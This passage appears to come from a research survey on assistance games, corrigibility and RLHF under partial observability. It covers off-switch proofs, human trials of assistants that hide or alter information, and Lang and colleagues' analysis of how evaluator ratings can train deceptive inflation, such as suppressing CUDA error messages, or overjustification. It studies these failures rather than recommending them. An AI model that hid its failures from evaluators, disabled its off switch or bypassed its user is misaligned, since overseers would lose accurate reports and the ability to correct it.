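A developer could also reward deference directly. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) adapts the game from Garber and colleagues and gives the assistant a weighted sum of five rewards, for waiting, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weight on waiting is so large that no gain on the task can outweigh it. Nayebi proves that this assistant always waits, whatever each player knows and even if the human makes mistakes.

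In the original file-deletion game, such an assistant would earn 1 instead of 7/4. But Nayebi's version lets the assistant send messages. If it tells the user which type of code it has, they earn 2, so they lose nothing if the assistant always waits. The reward for truthfulness penalizes only false statements, so a silent assistant gets it in full. Only the reward for the task can give the assistant a reason to mention the code type.

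Requiring the assistant to always wait for the user's decision also makes it safe to inform her, because she then decides alone and Good's theorem on free information applies. In the version example, showing her the full version number under this rule raises the payoff from 1 to 7/6, and the assistant still asks every time.

Deference alone does not make an assistant beneficial. Nayebi proves that an assistant can meet the conditions for accepting correction and still have a negative expected payoff. This could happen if the user approves harmful actions. To rule it out, Nayebi assumes that the human switches the assistant off whenever she expects that to be better, and that switching it off is not harmful on average. These assumptions guarantee only that the expected payoff is at least zero. The warehouse operator satisfies both assumptions when she approves a retrieval that seems to be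 worth 49, even when the bracket is bad.

### What the proofs assume

These models all assume that the human and the assistant share a payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that even if an optimal assistant bypasses the human only when this raises their payoff, she may have reason to object, because the payoff function may leave out some of what she cares about. In the file-deletion game, for example, the payoff function gives no value to being asked before a program deletes her files.

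Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, examine three further assumptions behind the original off-switch result, namely that the game happens only once, the human is rational, and asking her doesn't reduce the payoff. Garber and colleagues keep all three in their main results. Small changes to these assumptions can change whether the assistant should defer. When the action is worth either 4 or −2, the assistant does better to act alone if asking reduces the payoff by more than 1, or if the human answers wrongly more than a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. They also note that an assistant with another source of information might disable its switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. A one-round game can't include this possibility.

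The players must also know the game they are in. *New paper*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarizes Carey's response to the off-switch paper, which argues for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small verified module, because an entire prior or reward function is much harder to get right. In the file-deletion game, suppose legacy code on version 2.0 actually does damage worth −10, but the assistant still believes it is −1. The assistant runs legacy code without asking, and even if the user answers its questions about modern code correctly, they earn (3 − 10 + 5)/4 = −½ on average. If the assistant always asked, a user who knew about the damage would refuse every time and they would earn 0.

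## Simulations and trials with human participants

The proofs show that an assistant can have reason to hide things from the human it is helping, but few measure how strong that reason is. Emmons and colleagues measure it in a simulated game about choosing a product. Other researchers have tested parts of the theory on people by limiting their choices, altering what they see or withholding advice.

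### Choosing one of five products

The game has five products, each worth H + R to both the human and the assistant. H and R are random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the products were office chairs, H might be how comfortable a chair feels and R how well it is made. The human sees H for every product, while the assistant sees R for some products and never sees H. The assistant cannot send her messages, but it can hide products before she chooses.

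The simulated human is Boltzmann-rational and chooses based only on what she sees, so she picks each visible product with probability proportional to exp(βH). She assigns a hidden product a value of negative infinity, so she never picks it.

The assistant always hides the same number of products, k, which can be from zero to four. Emmons and colleagues prove that its best policy is to hide the k products with the lowest R, counting any R it can't see as ½. The assistant knows nothing about H, so each visible product seems equally likely to be the human's choice, and the assistant can only try to maximize the average R of the products it leaves visible.

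The simulations used 30,000 trials for each setting. In one set of runs, the assistant saw two R values while β varied from 0.01 to 100. In the other, the number of R values it saw varied from none to all five. An assistant that saw none did worse with each additional product it hid, as Theorem 4.2 would suggest, and the best number of products to hide rose with the number of R values the assistant saw. When β was 0.01, the assistant did best to hide four of the five products, which amounts to choosing for the human. At higher β the human chose more reliably, and hiding too many products wasted what she knew about H.

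We can work out exact payoffs for a perfectly reliable human, who always picks the visible product with the highest H. If n products are visible, her pick has an average H of n/(n + 1). Suppose the assistant sees two R values and hides one product. The hidden product's R, counted as ½ if unseen, is on average

∫₀^½ (1 − t)² dt = 7/24 ≈ 0.292

The five R values add up to 2.5 on average, so the four that remain average (2.5 − 0.292)/4 ≈ 0.552. The pair earns 0.8 + 0.552 = 1.352, compared with 5/6 + ½ ≈ 1.333 if the assistant hides nothing. The table shows the same calculation for the other cases. These are exact averages for the limiting case, not results from the published simulation.

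| R values the assistant sees | Hide 0 | Hide 1 | Hide 2 | Hide 3 | Hide 4 | Best number to hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | 1.300 | 1.250 | 1.167 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.333 | 1.331 | 1.292 | 1.229 | 1.125 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.333 | 1.352 | 1.333 | 1.292 | 1.208 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.333 | 1.366 | 1.370 | 1.346 | 1.266 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 1.377 | 1.398 | 1.389 | 1.306 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.333 | 1.383 | 1.417 | 1.417 | 1.333 | 2 or 3 |

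Hiding products from a perfectly reliable human adds only about 6% to the payoff, even when the assistant sees every R value. But the rule that the assistant must always hide the same number of products makes hiding look less useful than it is. In the second row, always hiding one product is slightly worse than hiding none, but the average would rise to 1.344 if the assistant hid the product it knows about only when that product's R was below ⅓.

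### Why an unreliable human does better with fewer products

A human who chooses at random gets an average H of ½ whatever the assistant does. If the assistant sees two R values, the pair with this human earns 1.000, 1.052, 1.083, 1.125 or 1.208 when the assistant hides 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 products. Hiding four earns 1.208 however she chooses, because only one product is left. Hiding four beats hiding three until β reaches about 2.3. At that level, she would pick the better of two products about 68% of the time if their H values differed by ⅓.

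In the manual-page example, by contrast, a human who chose almost at random did better when the assistant showed her everything. She could pick either flag whichever text she read, whereas here she can't pick a product that the assistant has hidden. If the assistant only blurred a product's H and left the product on the shelf, a random chooser would earn 1 however many products it blurred. The benefit of hiding things from a very unreliable human therefore comes from removing her options, not from withholding information. This is closer to an assistant that acts without asking than to one that leaves a log switched off.

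The simulated human also infers nothing from which product is missing. Suppose she knows that the assistant sees R for products 1 and 2 and always hides one product. If product 3 is missing, the R values of products 1 and 2 must both be above ½, since otherwise the assistant would have hidden one of them. Their expected value is then ¾, so she should treat each as worth ¼ more than either of the remaining two products. Because the simulated human does not make this inference, the simulation probably understates how much an assistant could communicate to a person who knew its rule.

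### Shortlists for people

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested how removing options affected 1,600 people. Each participant played ten rounds of a game about a forest fire on a ten-by-ten map. On every turn, the player put out one burning tile while the rest of the fire spread at random.

An AI agent rated the burning tiles from 0 to 1. After a small random adjustment to the ratings, the system let the player choose only tiles within a set margin of the highest-rated one. With a margin of 1 the player could choose any burning tile, and with a margin near 0 the AI agent effectively chose. The best margin was about 0.1. Players with that margin did 29.65% better than players without help and 2.31% better than the AI agent playing alone.

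In this game, a shortlist that left people some choice was better than either extreme, as in the simulation with a fairly reliable human. Its lead over the AI agent was small and may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the best margin using the same games on which they measured its performance.

The experiment doesn't show what happens when an assistant hides information. The system faded the tiles that players couldn't choose but left them on the map, so players had fewer options but could still see the fire. The AI agent saw the same map as the players and had no private information about the forest, so its only advantage was that it played better.

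### Changing what people see to correct their beliefs

In *Assisted Perception*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020) studied an assistant that changes the observations a person receives. They assumed that people misread some observations in predictable ways, so an altered observation may give a person a more accurate belief than the original would.

Their assistant first forms its own belief b about the state of the world. It then predicts what the user would believe after each observation õ that it could show her, and picks the one that brings her belief closest to its own:

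õ* = argmin D_KL( b ‖ b̂ᴴ(õ) )

Here b̂ᴴ(õ) is the user's predicted belief, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are the same. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that a room is hot, and three possible displays would leave the user 60%, 85% or 99% sure. The divergences are about 0.23, 0.01 and 0.14, so the assistant shows her the second display. The third would make her too confident.

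The prediction requires a model of how the user forms beliefs. When the researchers don't have this model in advance, the assistant watches her attempt some tasks and asks her after each one what she was trying to do. It works out how a competent person would have acted in each state and looks for beliefs that would make the user's actions sensible. Once it has the model, it no longer needs to know her goal.

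The assistant in Reddy and colleagues' study always tries to pass on what it believes, whereas an assistant in a POAG will leave the human less certain if that yields more reward.

Twelve people each did four tasks. The F statistics in the table compare the difference between conditions with the variation expected by chance, and larger values are stronger evidence of a real difference.

| Task | What the assistant did | Compared with | Result |
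|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing handwritten digits | Chose which row of the image to reveal next | Revealing rows at random | 74.2% correct against 71.7%; F(1, 5452) = 7.97, p < 0.01 |
| Driving with a delayed picture | Drew a prediction of the current view | Showing the delayed picture | Better driving scores; F(1, 11) = 41.01, p < 0.001 |
| Finding a goal on a grid | Chose which nearby object to mention | Mentioning objects as the environment supplied them | Reached the goal faster; F(1, 11) = 18.02, p < 0.01 |
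| Landing a spacecraft | Exaggerated the tilt gauge | Showing the true tilt | Kept the craft more level; F(1, 11) = 6.30, p < 0.05 |

In the digit task, participants saw a 28-row image one row at a time and guessed the digit after each row. The assistant tended to start with rows near the middle, which contain more of the digit. Its order was much better than going from top to bottom but only 2.5 percentage points better than a random order. The statistical test seems to count successive guesses about the same image as independent evidence, since it has thousands of degrees of freedom for 12 people. That would make the small difference look more certain than it is.

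The driving task had the clearest result. The picture alternated between updating normally and freezing, each for a quarter of a second. Participants could tell that there was a delay but tended to steer as if there were none. The assistant received the same delayed pictures, but it could use the driver's recent steering to predict the car's current position. When asked whether they could keep the car on the road, participants answered 1.67 out of 7 on average without help and 3.75 with it.

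In the grid task, participants had to work out where they were from the name of an object in front of them. The researchers left some objects off the participants' maps, so being told about those objects didn't help them. An assistant that assumed people knew every object kept mentioning the missing ones, because they were unique and would have identified the location. Participants didn't rate it as significantly more helpful than no assistant. The full version learned from earlier participants' moves that people ignored the missing objects, so it mentioned unique objects that were on the map instead. An assistant that chooses what to show can therefore fail if it is wrong about what the person knows.

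### The exaggerated tilt gauge

In the landing task, the assistant comes closest to showing someone a falsehood for her own good. Players fired thrusters to keep a spacecraft level, using a gauge that showed its tilt. The researchers made the craft itself hard to see, so players had to rely on the gauge. They suspected that people underestimate small tilts and correct them too late. The assistant learned from each player's actions how much she seemed to underestimate the tilt, and made the gauge show a larger tilt than the real one to compensate.

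Players kept the craft more level with the exaggerated gauge and found it easier to tell when the craft was tilted, with an average rating of 6.33 out of 7, compared with 5.67 without the exaggeration. They did not feel significantly better able to straighten it. The exaggeration does not count as interference under the definitions of Emmons and colleagues because it is reversible. Mentioning one object on the grid instead of another generally doesn't count either, because neither name is a garbling of the other. The study is therefore evidence that altered observations can help people, but it provides little evidence about interference as the theorems define it.

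The trial also has serious limits. Eleven of the 12 participants were men, and their average age was 25. In the grid and landing tasks, everyone used the full assistant last because it had to learn from earlier rounds, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Reddy and colleagues reply that performance stayed roughly flat before the assistant was switched on and improved sharply afterwards. Practice therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gain, though a balanced order would have been more convincing.

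The researchers also didn't measure what participants believed. A gauge that swings further might make people react sooner even if their estimate of the tilt doesn't change. The researchers did measure beliefs in simulated users, one of which had to find its way around a house from the names of objects. The assistant raised this user's success rate from 73% to 100%, and the probability the user typically gave to its true position rose from about 18% to 49%. Replacing the observations at random lowered the success rate to 2%. These results show that the method works when the assistant's model of the user is correct, but the model is less certain to be correct for people.

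### Whether people learn to correct a distorted signal

The method also assumes that people keep forming beliefs the same way after the assistant starts altering what they see. A player who noticed that the gauge exaggerated might start to discount it. Reddy and colleagues say that users tend to benefit when they adapt, but their players had only ten short landings with the altered gauge.

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) provide evidence on how quickly people adapt. They asked 200 people to judge whether an AI had correctly identified the most common color in a cloud of moving dots. The colors were equally common, so the only useful clue was the AI's stated confidence. This was too high for some participants, too low for others, and reversed for another group, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. After each of the 50 rounds, participants learned whether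 they were right.

People adjusted well when the AI overstated or understated its confidence. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten, and with an underconfident AI, it rose from 62% to 88%. People who saw ordinary confidence scores ended up about as accurate, improving from 62% to 86%. This suggests that players might eventually learn to discount an exaggerated gauge, so the assistant would have to keep updating its model of them.

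The reversed signal was much harder. Accuracy started at 42%, which is worse than guessing, and reached only 69%. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of this group were still right at most 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. A model fitted to their answers suggests that these participants had stopped trusting high confidence but had not learned to distrust it, and largely ignored the scores.

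A reversed score loses no information, like the thermometer display that flips every reading, and someone who interpreted it perfectly would be right 97% of the time. Nearly half the participants could not use it even with constant feedback. A user whose assistant flips a reading will rarely get feedback this quickly, so the harm that the definitions of interference leave out could be considerable.

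### When advice makes people less accurate

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, studied a program that decides when to show people a machine's advice. For each case x, it estimates how much the advice would reduce the average person's errors:

VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

VoI is the value of information, r₀ is the expected error rate without the advice, and r₁ is the expected error rate with it. The program shows the advice only if VoI is positive. If there is a limit on how often it can show advice, it does so only in the cases with the largest expected benefit.

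The value of information can be negative for real people, though it never is for the ideal decision-maker in Good's theorem. In data from earlier experiments on spotting fraudulent emails, people were right about 79% of the time without advice and 76% when they always got it. A program allowed to show advice in up to 30% of cases raised accuracy to about 81%. When people had to identify objects in noisy images, advice raised accuracy from about 77% to 85%, and withholding it in a few cases added at most another percentage point.

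The researchers then ran two new trials with 545 participants in total. Each person classified 20 emails or images. Some could ask for advice on up to 6 or 14 cases, while for others the program decided when to give it. On images, people were more accurate when the program decided (80% against 77%). On emails, there was no significant difference (82% against 83%).

One reason may be that people were less willing to follow advice they hadn't asked for. In the email trial, they agreed with the advice 85% of the time when the program had chosen to show it and 96% when they had requested it. If the participants in the program's group had always followed the advice it showed them, their accuracy would have been 85% instead of 82%. The trial wasn't designed to show that this reluctance caused the difference, but it suggests that an assistant should consider how a person will react to being shown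 information, as well as what she would learn from it.

These trials compare a program's choices with the choices people make themselves. No group always saw the advice, so the evidence that withholding it can help comes from the earlier data.

### No trial of the full game

None of these studies tests a POAG. In the forest-fire game everyone had full information about the state, and in the dot and email experiments the goal was not hidden. Reddy and colleagues' assistant didn't know the user's goal while it was helping her, but its objective was to match her beliefs to its own, not to maximize a shared reward.

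The trial of *AssistanceZero* used an assistance game in which participants built houses in Minecraft with an assistant that couldn't see the plan. Participants needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone, and rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper. But they could see everything relevant in the game, so the assistant had no information it could hide from them.

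Emmons and colleagues leave tests with human participants to future work. Researchers could start with the paper's product game. They could give people the H values, let an assistant hide products with low R, and tell only half of the participants what rule it follows. If the informed group did better, that would be evidence that people can learn from what is missing. A third group could see every product with some H values blurred, which would separate the effect of losing information from that of having fewer options.

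The amount of feedback would matter too. Li and Steyvers corrected people after every round. In the drone-supervision game in *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), however, participants had to interpret an AI assistant's alerts without any scores or feedback on how well they were detecting things. Someone using a filtered list is often in that position, because she may never find out what the assistant removed.

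## Proofs about training on feedback from partial observations

An assistant trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) maximizes its ratings, unlike the assistants in the earlier proofs, which maximize the human's actual reward. Lang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) prove that when raters see only part of the assistant's work, RLHF can teach it to hide its failures or to give up real value to look good.

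### How a run looks to the evaluator

In their model, the assistant sees the full state of the world and acts over several steps. A run is the sequence of states s that results, and its true return is

G(s) = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ)

where R is the evaluator's own reward function. She doesn't see the run itself, only an observation of it, O(s), such as a log. Different runs can leave the same log, so she forms a belief B(s | o) about which run produced the log o. She then values the log at the average return of the runs that might lie behind it:

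(BG)(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) G(s)

When she compares two logs, she is Boltzmann-rational about these averages, so she usually picks the log with the higher one.

Ordinary RLHF treats her choices as if she had compared the runs themselves. The Boltzmann formula can be inverted, so with enough comparisons the training can work out how much better she thinks one option is than another. If she saw everything, this would recover G up to a constant, and adding a constant to every return doesn't change which policy is best. When she sees only logs, the same calculation recovers the return as it looks to her:

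G_obs(s) = (BG)(O(s))

The true value of the assistant's policy π is J(π), the average of G over the runs that π produces. RLHF maximizes the policy's apparent value, J_obs(π), which is the average of G_obs.

This result assumes unlimited comparisons, a learned return function flexible enough to represent G_obs, and observations fully determined by the run. It also covers direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function.

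### Suppressing error messages

In the paper's main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA. The drivers are worth 1 to the evaluator, CUDA is worth another 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The assistant can log everything, or it can redirect error messages so that a failure doesn't appear in the log. A success appears either way. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so hiding a failure subtracts a further r.

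Suppose the log reports the drivers and contains nothing about CUDA. The assistant either stopped after the drivers, for a return of 1, or hid a failure, for a return of −4 − r. If p_H is the probability she gives to a hidden failure, she values this log at

(1 − p_H) × 1 + p_H × (−4 − r) = 1 − p_H(5 + r)

A failure in plain view is worth −4. Hiding it therefore looks better whenever 1 − p_H(5 + r) is above −4, which means

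p_H < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, hiding stops being advantageous only when the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a failure lies behind a silent log. With r = 20, the threshold is 20%. The threshold doesn't depend on how often the installation works.

For r = 1, the table shows each policy's actual value and its apparent value to evaluators with different levels of suspicion.

| Chance that CUDA installs | Policy | True value | Apparent value if p_H = 50% | Apparent value if p_H = 90% |
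|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Try CUDA and log everything | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Try CUDA and suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Try CUDA and log everything | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Try CUDA and suppress errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When the installation works half the time, the less suspicious evaluator trains the assistant to suppress errors, and the more suspicious one trains it to follow the best policy, which is to log everything.

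When the attempt works only 10% of the time, the assistant should stop after the drivers, but neither evaluator teaches it to. The less suspicious one again rewards suppressing errors. The more suspicious one assumes that a log with no output from the attempt hides a failure, so the assistant makes an attempt that will probably fail, with errors visible, to show that it isn't hiding one. No level of suspicion makes stopping look best, because an attempt with errors suppressed leaves the same log as stopping if it fails and shows a success if it works. Telling evaluators to be more suspicious would therefore fix the first case but not this one.

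### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure separately how far the evaluator overestimates and underestimates a run:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the average overestimation and underestimation errors over the runs that a policy π produces. Compared with a truly optimal policy, π shows deceptive inflation if its Ē⁺ and its apparent value are both higher. It shows overjustification if its Ē⁻ and its true value are both lower.

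Suppressing errors when the chance of success and p_H are both 50% is deceptive inflation. The evaluator overestimates this policy by 1.5 on average, but she would judge the open policy correctly. The attempt with a 10% chance of success and p_H at 90% is overjustification. It removes an underestimation error of 5.4 but lowers the true value from 1 to −2.5.

The second term may sound odd because it counts informing the evaluator as a failure. Lang and colleagues illustrate it with a doctoral student who meets with an advisor for an hour a week. If the student spends the whole hour going through last week's work in detail, the advisor is better informed, but they have no time left to plan what to do next.

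Their Theorem 4.5 shows that at least one of these two failures occurs whenever RLHF goes wrong. Let π* be a truly optimal policy that doesn't have the highest apparent value, and let π_obs be a policy that has the highest apparent value but isn't truly optimal. Then π_obs shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof takes a few lines. A run can't be both overestimated and underestimated, so G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻ for every run. Averaging over the runs of a policy gives

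J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

Compared with π*, the policy π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so the left side is larger for π_obs. The right side must be larger too, which we can rearrange as

[Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] > 0

At least one bracket must be positive. If the first is positive, overestimation and apparent value have both risen, which is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, underestimation and true value have both fallen, which is overjustification.

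Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) quantify the result in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. The two brackets, which together measure how far the evaluator's errors shift, must add up to at least J(π*) − J(π_obs), the true value lost under this kind of training. In the hopeless attempt, the errors shift by 5.4 and the loss is 3.5.

The theorem is very general because it is mostly arithmetic. It doesn't require the evaluator's beliefs to be reasonable or the assistant to intend anything. For the same reason, we can't use it to estimate how often or how badly RLHF goes wrong.

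Overestimation alone also doesn't show that training has failed. Suppose the best available action leads to a result that looks just like an even better one, which the assistant can rarely achieve. The evaluator will overrate the action, but RLHF will still correctly choose it. Lang and colleagues give examples of all four combinations, including a policy that is better than it looks but still not the best.

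### A log that nobody wants to read

In a second example, the assistant has installed Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful installation adds 5 to the reward and a failed one subtracts 1. By default, the log records only errors, so a successful installation leaves the same log as not trying. The assistant can switch on verbose logging, which shows that the installation worked but gives the evaluator far more output to read, and this reduces the reward by r when the installation succeeds.

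Suppose the installation works half the time and r = 1. Leaving out the value of Python, a quiet installation is worth 2, a verbose one 1.5 and stopping 0. The evaluator gives probability p_D to a silent log meaning that NumPy is installed, so stopping looks worth 5p_D to her. It looks better than the verbose installation if p_D is above 0.3, or in general, for a chance of success p, if

p_D > [p(6 − r) − 1] / 5

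A trusting evaluator with p_D = 0.9 trains the assistant to stop after installing Python, which looks worth 4.5 to her even though NumPy is never installed. A doubtful evaluator with p_D = 0.1 trains it to use verbose logging, which proves that NumPy was installed but loses half a point because she would rather not read the extra output. Neither evaluator trains the assistant to install NumPy quietly, because that can never look better than stopping after Python. A successful quiet installation leaves the same log as stopping, and a failed one adds an error message.

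Lang and colleagues checked both thresholds by running ordinary RLHF with a simulated evaluator, using different penalties and beliefs. In the first example, the trained assistant switched policies exactly where the formula predicts. In the second, it used verbose logging in four cases where it should have stopped.

Another of their examples shows that an evaluator cannot always avoid the problem by choosing her ratings more cleverly. In everyday terms, an assistant can do a job, fake it or leave it undone. A finished job and a faked one look the same, and an honest attempt occasionally fails and leaves the job visibly undone. If she rates jobs that look finished above undone ones, faking scores best because it always looks finished. If she rates them lower, leaving the job undone scores best. No consistent set of ratings makes the honest attempt score better than both alternatives.

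The incentive also extends to conditions the assistant didn't cause. In another example, some runs start in a bad state by chance, and a worthwhile step would reveal this. RLHF can teach the assistant to skip that step to hide the bad start. If the start was good, the assistant may take a harmful step to reveal it.

In all these cases, the evaluator lacks information about what has already happened. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes this from a user's failure to predict what will happen next, and objects that Lang and colleagues consider the user's welfare only during the interaction. A user may see the whole installation and rate it highly, then find a week later that it broke her other software. Lang and colleagues' model could probably cover this case if the run included the following week as an unobserved part, but the examples don't include it.

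### Why the assistant in a POAG reveals its errors

With the payoffs of the CUDA example and a 50% chance of success, an assistant in a POAG would log everything, because that is worth 3.5 and suppressing errors is worth 3, regardless of how the evaluator interprets the log. If the evaluator also had to make a decision afterwards, as in the log case from Emmons and colleagues, the error message would help her, and the assistant would have another reason to show it.

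The assistant in a POAG maximizes J instead of J_obs, which is enough to explain the difference. But POAG theorems about optimal pairs also assume that the human knows the assistant's policy, and this alone would remove the incentive even if the assistant cared only about its ratings. Lang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator knows the policy and reasons perfectly, then J_obs(π) = J(π) for every policy. Her estimates may be too high for some runs and too low for others, but they average out:

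E[ E[G | o, π] | π ] = E[G | π]

She could even rate the policy correctly on average without seeing any logs, simply by working out how well it does.

If the assistant always tries CUDA with errors suppressed, an evaluator who knows this takes every silent log as a failure, so her p_H is 1. The policy then looks worth 11 − ½ × (10 + 6) = 3, its true value. If the assistant always stops after the drivers, her p_H is 0 and the policy looks worth 1, also its true value. RLHF goes wrong because it compares the two policies using a single p_H, which can't be right for both.

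So it may not help if her beliefs are calibrated while she gives ratings. Suppose the assistant she is rating stops after the drivers half the time and otherwise tries CUDA with errors suppressed. Half of its runs are honest stops and a quarter are hidden failures, so one silent log in three conceals a failure, and she correctly sets p_H at ⅓. This is below the 83% threshold, so RLHF trains the assistant to suppress errors every time. Now every silent log conceals a failure, and she overestimates the new policy by 2 on average. She could discover the change if she knew that half of all installations fail and noticed that no error message ever appeared. A new round of ratings would then favor logging everything.

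Suppressing errors in this example isn't interference under Emmons and colleagues' definitions, because a hidden failure and an open one are separate states with different rewards, so the actions that lead to them have different effects. Lang and colleagues let observations depend only on the state and leave out assistants that influence observations more directly, for example by telling the evaluator how their work turned out.

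The two theories also imply different remedies. Better communication between the players, or a more reliable human, can remove a POAG assistant's reasons for hiding things. But better communication wouldn't stop an assistant that maximizes its ratings from hiding things, because it could send false reports.

Yet when RLHF is written as a POAG, the assistant in an optimal pair would treat the human's choice as evidence of what she believed she was comparing. Ordinary RLHF ignores that belief, so one possible repair is to account for it.

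### Modeling what the evaluator believes

Suppose the developers know B, the evaluator's belief about each log. They can then search for a return function G that would explain her choices, which determine BG up to a constant. Lang and colleagues work out when this search has a unique answer.

Two return functions lead to the same choices if the difference between them, G′, averages to zero under her beliefs for every log. The set of all such differences is the kernel of B, written ker B. Many of them are impossible, however, because the return has to be a sum of rewards for individual states. If Γ is the operation that adds up a reward function along each run, the possible return functions are its image, im Γ. A return function G̃ therefore fits all her choices exactly when

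G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

where c is a constant. Lang and colleagues call this overlap the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, her feedback determines the true return, apart from the harmless constant.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose the evaluator thinks both cases are equally likely when she sees that log. If we add 100 to the reward for success with errors suppressed and subtract 100 from the reward for success with full logging, the average reward she expects for that log stays the same, and so do all her choices. A learning algorithm can't use her choices to rule out the altered reward function, and an assistant trained on it would always suppress errors.

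The NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though a quiet success and an early stop look identical. The value of stopping after Python follows from three runs that she can identify with certainty. It equals the value of installing Python and then failing at NumPy, minus the value of failing at NumPy straight away, plus the value of doing nothing. Given this value and her p_D, we can calculate the value of the quiet success from her rating of the silent log.

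Lang and colleagues tested the repair in four versions of these examples. They gave the learning algorithm a simulated evaluator's beliefs and her exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of runs, then computed the best policy for the learned reward function. Each test gave the same result in all ten training runs.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with her beliefs modeled | Truly optimal |
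|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% sure it hides a failure | Suppress errors | Suppress errors | Log everything |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% sure it hides a failure | Try and log everything | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% sure NumPy is installed | Stop | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% sure NumPy is installed | Install with verbose log | Install quietly | Install quietly |

The repair found the best policy in three of the four cases, and ordinary RLHF found it in none. The second row has the same ambiguity as the first, so the repair's success there was not guaranteed, and the authors attribute it to luck. Only the two NumPy results follow from the theory. In both, the evaluator underestimates the policy she ends up with, by 2.25 on average in the last row, so an assistant that does what she wants may have to look worse to her than one that doesn't.

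The repair could do harm when the feedback leaves the return function ambiguous. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some return functions fit the feedback perfectly but lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF does.

The developers also won't know B exactly. If the ambiguity is zero, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return, at most in proportion to it. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a related problem in which the learning algorithm is the one that can't see the state and has to infer it from an imperfect model of the world. They prove that the average error in its inferences after t steps is at most

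c(1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α)

where c grows with the errors in the model and α, which must be below 1, measures how strongly errors carry over from one step to the next. If α is ½, for instance, the error never exceeds 2c. The resulting error in the learned reward has one part that shrinks as people supply more comparisons and another, caused by the faulty model, that doesn't. Collecting more ratings is therefore no substitute for a better model.

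The condition on α requires any two states to have some chance of leading to the same next state, so the influence of past states must fade to some extent. A machine on which CUDA reliably stays installed or stays absent doesn't satisfy this condition.

### Beliefs about features

A bigger difficulty is that nobody has beliefs of the kind that B describes. An evaluator reading a log of several thousand lines doesn't assign a probability to every sequence of states that could have produced it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suppose instead that she thinks in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security hole. Each feature ω has a value r(ω) to her. The true return depends on how strongly each feature is present in the run, λ(s, ω), while her rating depends on how strongly she believes it to be present,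 ε(o, ω):

G(s) = Σ_ω λ(s, ω) r(ω)

rating(o) = Σ_ω ε(o, ω) r(ω)

In one example, an evaluator judges code by four features: vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. She rates four pieces of code, one of which has a vulnerability that she doesn't notice. Her ratings then contain no information about how she feels about vulnerabilities, so a reward function that rewards the assistant for writing vulnerable code fits her feedback perfectly.

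The solution is to add a fifth piece of code with a vulnerability she notices. Suppose she rates code 1 when validity is the only feature she sees, and −4 when she also sees a vulnerability. A vulnerability is then worth −5 to her. The piece in which she missed one also got a 1, but its true value is 1 − 5 = −4. Developers who know she missed the vulnerability can correct the rating, even though she still hasn't found it.

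More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every run are a weighted sum of the features she believes she saw in the examples. Applying the same weights to her ratings then gives the true return. She can misjudge many examples, but she must sometimes notice each harmful feature that can occur. The earlier model is a special case in which the features are individual steps of a run, and its ambiguity is again the overlap of ker B and im Γ.

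Knowing something about the evaluator's values in advance can also remove ambiguity. Lang and Forré describe a robot hand that should press a button on a two-by-two grid, which the evaluator sees only from one side. Some positions of the hand and button look the same to her as their mirror images, so her feedback can't rule out a reward function that rewards a press in one position and penalizes it in the mirror image. If the developers assume that she doesn't care about the difference between left and right or front and back, her feedback determines the return.

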